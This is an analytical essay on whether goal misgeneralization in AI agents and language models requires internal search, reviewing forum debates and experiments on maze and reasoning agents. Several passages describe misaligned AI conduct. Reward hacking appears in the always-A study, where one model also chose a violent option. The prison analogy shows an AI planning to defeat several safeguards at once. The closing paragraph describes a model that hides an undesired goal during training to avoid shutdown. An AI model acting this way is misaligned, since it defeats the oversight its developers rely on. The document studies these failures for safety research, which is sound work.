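The chosen reading of "search" can decide claim B before anyone runs a test. If taking the highest score counts as search, nearly any trained agent can be described as searching, and B is false or trivial. If search requires complete plans that the network scores one at a time, even the Sokoban network may not qualify, because it strengthens and weakens parts of routes. The tests in the table matter most for the readings in between, which count an agent as searching if it compares options by predicting where they lead.

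## Whether the search-based framework is still needed

Claim C is that the search-based framework is unnecessary, because goal misgeneralization can occur without search. Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that a trained system can competently pursue the wrong thing, but they disagree about how much theory to add to that observation.

### How much of the framework to keep

Barnett wanted to add very little. He recommended the term "malign generalization" for cases where a system trained on one objective does something so bad in deployment that its designers would rather it had failed completely. The term applies whether or not the system uses search or even has goals. He also pointed to humans, the usual example of mesa-optimizers because evolution selected them for reproduction and they pursue other things. Barnett thought that people usually weigh no more than three or four options,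 and he doubted that the brain scores them with an explicit objective. If humans are dangerous without fitting the 2019 definition, an AI system could be too.

Commenters objected that people do sometimes plan explicitly, for example to get out of debt. The commenter who had imagined the prisoner working on an escape for an hour a day used arithmetic to explain why occasional planning matters. Suppose a prison has five layers of security, and each works 90% of the time. An inmate who would only walk out through an open door needs all five to fail by chance, a probability of 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. An inmate who plans can arrange for all five to fail together. Safeguards around an AI system could fail in the same way. A stored response might get past a safeguard that resembled something in training, but getting past several unfamiliar ones at once seems to need planning.

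Rohin Shah, first author of Shah et al. (2022), replied that the definition affects the remedies but not the risk. A tool for finding an explicit objective in a network's weights might fail on a system that plans only occasionally. He thought it very unlikely that most powerful AI systems would be optimizers in the 2019 sense, and hoped that research wouldn't specialize in agents that search explicitly. He would still describe the problem in terms of goals, using the intentional stance.

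Yet in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, Shah put the chance of a mesa-optimizer at about 70% if researchers reach artificial general intelligence within two decades using essentially current techniques. He reasoned that gradient descent is too simple and inefficient to do sophisticated learning itself, so training would have to produce a system that does. A system could learn efficiently without comparing plans against a stored objective, so the two opinions may not conflict. But they show how much a forecast about mesa-optimizers depends on how the forecaster defines the term.

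A co-author of the 2019 paper was happy to drop its claim that trained agents are well described as optimizers, but wanted to keep its claim that their goals generally differ from the reward used to select them. Any reasonable account of goals, even the intentional stance, should allow that distinction. But the co-author thought dropping theory altogether would be too limiting, because solutions would probably come from a definite view of how agents are structured. The CoinRun and Maze agents fit this reduced framework well, because their behavioural objectives differ from their rewards whatever their networks compute.

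Hubinger kept more of the original search-based framework. He thought, though he was uncertain, that all the models he worried about most do some internal search in a meaningful sense, at least as much as humans do. If they do, researchers might be able to separate a model into parts and examine each one.

Langosco and colleagues give another reason to keep mesa-optimization and goal misgeneralization separate. A mesa-optimizer could cause harm while pursuing the right objective if it used means its designers didn't want, as when a prediction system makes its own forecasts come true. It could also deceive its designers during training, before it reached any new setting. Neither case fits the paper's definition of goal misgeneralization, so without the search-based framework we would need another way to analyse both. Langosco and colleagues also mention the possibility of widening "mesa-optimization"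 to cover every misgeneralized goal, but then we could no longer infer from the term how a system works.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* widens the idea of a goal to cover model-free agents, but it also shows what a planning-based theory can contribute. Its example is an agent that plans with a learned model of its environment and evaluates the results with a learned model of the reward. Improving the environment model should make the agent more capable, but if the reward model is biased, the agent will also get better at reaching the wrong outcome. An agent that doesn't plan would have a similar problem, since a CoinRun agent that jumps better reaches the wrong end of the level more often. But the planner's improvement should extend to more situations, because an accurate model of the environment is useful even where the agent has no trained response.

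### Predicting the wrong goal from the training

The framework would have less to explain if a theory without search could predict which wrong goals agents learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, developed such a theory for small maze agents. They used PPO to train convolutional networks to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and then trained copies of these agents to reach a second object. They tested 108 agents in mazes containing two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object each agent reached first.

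The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score s for each agent and assumed that the agent would prefer object A to object B with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

If three objects score 2, 1 and 0, the agent should prefer each object to the next one down 73% of the time, and the first to the third 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agents chose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour did, and goals from the first stage of training persisted after the second. When the two goal objects shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more and learned less about the new feature.

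Brown and Young then predicted these preferences from the training history alone. Their method replaces the network with a few numbers that determine which objects an agent prefers, without modeling how the network gets from an image to a move. It simulates training by repeatedly adjusting those numbers in the direction that would earn more reward. They report that it predicts the agents' choices well, even for kinds of training sequence they hadn't used to fit it.

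Of the experiments, Brown and Young's best supports claim C, because they predict learned goals without referring to search. But the claim needs a comparison between agents that search and agents that don't, which they didn't make. A planner with a stored objective could also have consistent preferences. Their scores describe which object an agent prefers, not how it would get past a new obstacle on the way to it. Researchers could apply the same method to networks like the Sokoban agent and see whether the predictions get worse.

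### Whether training favours search

Hubinger and colleagues argue that training should favour search, partly because training tends to favour simpler solutions. A network that stores a good response for every situation needs a long description. A search procedure with a simple objective can be much shorter because it works out responses as it needs them.

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a forum post from 2022, argues that this reasoning confuses short programs with programs that need little computation. Its extreme example is bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it until it is in order. The program is very short, but it needs about 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort ten different items. A network has a fixed amount of computation and memory for each output. The post's hypothetical network has 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per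 step, and 100 kilobytes of memory. Whatever the network uses for search is unavailable for computing better responses directly.

Shah similarly argued that a model that can do 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. He found it plausible that it would compare ten plans, or even a million, but thought that generating those plans would then be most of the work.

The bit count that NicholasKees and janus suggest shows when this is true. Picking a sequence of 20 moves takes 40 bits. Choosing the best of ten proposals supplies log₂ 10, or about 3.3, of those bits, and the process that generated the proposals supplies the rest. Choosing the best of a million supplies about 20 bits, or half. A sequence of 100 moves takes 200 bits, so choosing the best of a million supplies only about a tenth.

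A wrong goal could therefore lie in either part of such a system. A Maze agent might compare its proposed routes by how close they come to the cheese, but if its habits only produced routes to the top-right corner, it would still end up in the corner. The objective used for the comparison would already be correct, so changing it wouldn't help.

The usual reply to the efficiency argument is that search helps with new problems. One commenter described a child learning logic puzzles. She used a lot of trial and error at first, then began to recognize solutions at once, but went back to trial and error when the puzzles changed. John Wentworth argued this more broadly in *What’s General-Purpose Search* (2022). It begins with a man whose job has included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad in time for Christmas. He is unlikely to have had a stored response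 for each task.

Wentworth also objected that the post defined search too narrowly. He defines a search process as one that takes in a problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it. Listing and scoring every option is only the least efficient way to do this. People spend most of their effort on subproblems and analogies, and consider few complete solutions. The post's author replied that a method which evaluates so few candidates isn't very "search-like". They agree on much of what efficient problem-solving looks like, but not on whether to call it search.

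How much search training favours should depend on how often the agent meets problems that its stored responses can't handle. Suppose adding search costs an agent 1% of its reward on familiar problems, because it has less computation left for other things, and gains it 50% on unfamiliar ones. If q is the share of unfamiliar problems in training, search pays when

$$0.5\,q > 0.01\,(1-q)$$

which is true once q exceeds about 2%. These figures are invented, but they show that a fairly small share of hard problems could be enough. The post allows for this. It expects that search may develop where there are few regularities to exploit, and gives agents in randomized mazes as an example.

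The evidence so far partly supports both sides. The Sokoban network learned to choose between routes even though its computation per move is fixed, so efficiency doesn't prevent training from producing search. But the network works with a few partial routes and never lists complete solutions, as the efficiency argument would lead us to expect. The argument gives some further support to claim B in CoinRun, where a rule about distance can handle most jumps.

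Whether goal misgeneralization requires search may depend on how the new setting differs from training. Moving the coin in CoinRun changed the reward's location but not the skills the agent needed, so stored responses still worked. An agent that had to solve an unfamiliar problem to reach its wrong goal would probably need something more like search.

### Models that reason in text

The efficiency argument assumes a fixed amount of computation per answer, but language models trained to reason in text can use more by writing out intermediate steps, or by trying an approach, rejecting it and starting another. After OpenAI introduced its o-series of reasoning models, one commenter called Shah's remark about inefficiency ironic in retrospect, since researchers were now enthusiastic about using more computation on each answer. Another expected such models to generate many lines of thought and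 discard the bad ones, and thought people could easily redirect this search by changing the prompt or the evaluator.

Shah stood by his view. He had always expected models to do better when they thought for longer, and he seriously doubted that the first AI systems to transform society would contain an explicitly represented goal that researchers could find and replace. When a system writes out its plans, it is hard to deny that it is planning, but the text may not contain the objective that determines its behavior.

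In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) ran an experiment similar to CoinRun on language models. They turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and trained models on 1,266 of them by reinforcement learning. In one version of the training, the right answer was always option A. The reward was correct every time, but a model could earn it either by solving the problem or by choosing A. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the right answer in random positions.

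Many models had learned to choose A. Llama 3.1 8B chose it 94% of the time, compared with 26% after training with shuffled answers. Its accuracy fell from 82% to 31%. But the models' written reasoning often still reached the right answer. In one problem about the prices of juice boxes, a model correctly worked out a difference of $2, which was option D, and then chose A.

Mishra and colleagues counted how often a model's reasoning was right but its choice was wrong. They used a strict check for the right number at the end of the reasoning, and a second language model to judge whether the reasoning supported the right solution. The table gives these cases as a share of all test questions.

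| Model | Strict check: shuffled training | Strict check: always A | Judge: shuffled training | Judge: always A |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.2% | 28.6% | 11.4% | 42.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.0% | 19.3% | 5.7% | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.2% | 4.4% | 4.0% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.2% | 1.7% | 2.5% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5% | 15.6% | 2.2% | 29.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.7% | 9.9% | 31.1% | 26.9% |

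The smallest Qwen model in the table answered about 74% of questions wrongly after the biased training. In those cases its reasoning was right roughly 39% of the time by the strict check and 58% by the judge, so the model had kept much of its ability. The judge is less reliable for weak models, since it reported a mismatch in 31% of Gemma's answers even after training with shuffled options. The larger Qwen models mostly kept solving the problems and choosing the right option, so their low figures don't mean they reasoned badly.

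In the mismatched answers, the wrong goal seems to lie in a habit that selects the answer after the reasoning, which isn't itself aimed at A. But the order of training may have encouraged this habit. Models first learned to give only a letter, then to give the letter before the reasoning, and finally to reason first. They could have learned to choose A before they had any reasoning to base the choice on. Training models to reason first from the beginning would test this.

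A habit can also distort the reasoning. Mishra and colleagues contrast their result with Turpin and colleagues (2023), who made A the right answer in every example in a prompt. The models then wrote reasoning that justified A without mentioning the pattern, and accuracy fell by up to 36%. A monitor that compared the reasoning with the answer would catch the juice-box error but could miss this kind of error.

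These experiments are a limited test of the framework, because adding up prices isn't a comparison of plans and choosing A takes about as much skill as pressing right. A better test would give a reasoning model a long task with several possible routes and a goal that its training left ambiguous. If the model wrote a plan for the wrong goal, researchers could change the target named in the plan and let the model continue. If its actions followed the new target, the written plan would be guiding them. If the model went back to pursuing the old target, something outside the text would be setting the goal.

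### What the remedies assume

Developers can use more varied training to reduce goal misgeneralization without knowing whether an agent plans. Shah and colleagues trained agents to collect apples in a grid while monsters chased them, with shields available for protection. Agents trained in 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around, and in longer episodes they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Agents trained in 100-step episodes also experienced the later, safer period, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained in the full 200-step episodes.

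The difficulty is knowing which situations to add. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, propose letting an adversary find them. They define a policy's regret in a level θ as the reward it loses compared with the best possible policy:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Here V is the total reward a policy can expect, with later rewards counting for less. Ordinary training maximizes the average of V over a fixed set of levels. Minimax regret training lets an adversary choose the levels where the policy's regret is highest, and trains the policy to minimize that regret.

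Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes. A policy that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so ordinary training could settle on it if any policy within 0.02 of the best is accepted. If the cheese is elsewhere in 90% of deployment mazes, and the policy loses more than 0.8 in each of those, it loses more than 0.72 on average. An adversary would choose only mazes with the cheese elsewhere, where the policy's regret is above 0.8, so the policy would fail the same 0.02 threshold.

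Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy is within a given threshold of the minimax optimum, its reward is within that threshold of the best possible on any mix of the levels available to the adversary. The proof treats a policy only as a rule for choosing actions, so it applies equally to a planner and a look-up table. In their grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods produced misgeneralized goals less often than ordinary training did, but didn't always find the ideal policy. These methods also need a reward that stays correct in the unusual levels the adversary picks.

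Varied training can correct a model's behaviour in one setting but not in another. Mishra and colleagues trained their biased models for another 200 steps with shuffled answers. Several recovered on mathematics, but two of the three Qwen2.5 1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of questions from a general-knowledge test. The same model had also learned to choose "earning money by killing people" over honest work in 84% of samples when the violent option was A, and never when it was B. After the extra training, it still chose the violent option in 70% of samples when that option was A.

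Other remedies depend on how the agent works. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses agents that propose targets and plan towards them. A separate estimator evaluates each target, including whether the agent can reach it, and can reject bad ones. An estimator like this might have stopped the keys-and-chests agent from chasing the key icons, which it could never collect. It would help less if the agent pursued surplus keys or the corner of a maze, because the agent can reach those. The estimator also wouldn't help an agent that only follows learned responses, because such an agent doesn't propose targets.

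Researchers can read an objective out of a network only if the network contains one. Some hope to go further and "retarget the search", which means finding the objective inside a network and replacing it with a better one. This requires a represented target, but perhaps not search in the strict sense. Editing the Maze agent's record of the cheese often redirected the agent, whether or not it planned its route. But its tendency to go to the corner, which most needed correcting, was harder to control.

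Even a network that does search may be hard to retarget. The chess program Stockfish combines search with specialized rules for judging whether a position is likely to win. As one commenter pointed out, those rules and its tables of solved endgames would be useless if we gave it the new goal of having as many pawns as possible. Shah made the same objection about A*, since changing its goal also means changing the estimates that guide it. A network that relies mostly on learned habits would have the same problem.

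The framework matters most for a system that can tell training from deployment. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that pursues an undesired goal but behaves well during training because it knows its designers might otherwise shut it down. Varied training might not expose this model. An adversary that could only build levels the model recognized as training would also fail to expose it, since the minimax guarantee covers only the levels the adversary can use. Shah and colleagues suggest looking inside the network for signs that it represents its own behaviour as unwanted. A model would need to represent this to hide its goal, whereas a mere habit of running right would leave no such signs.
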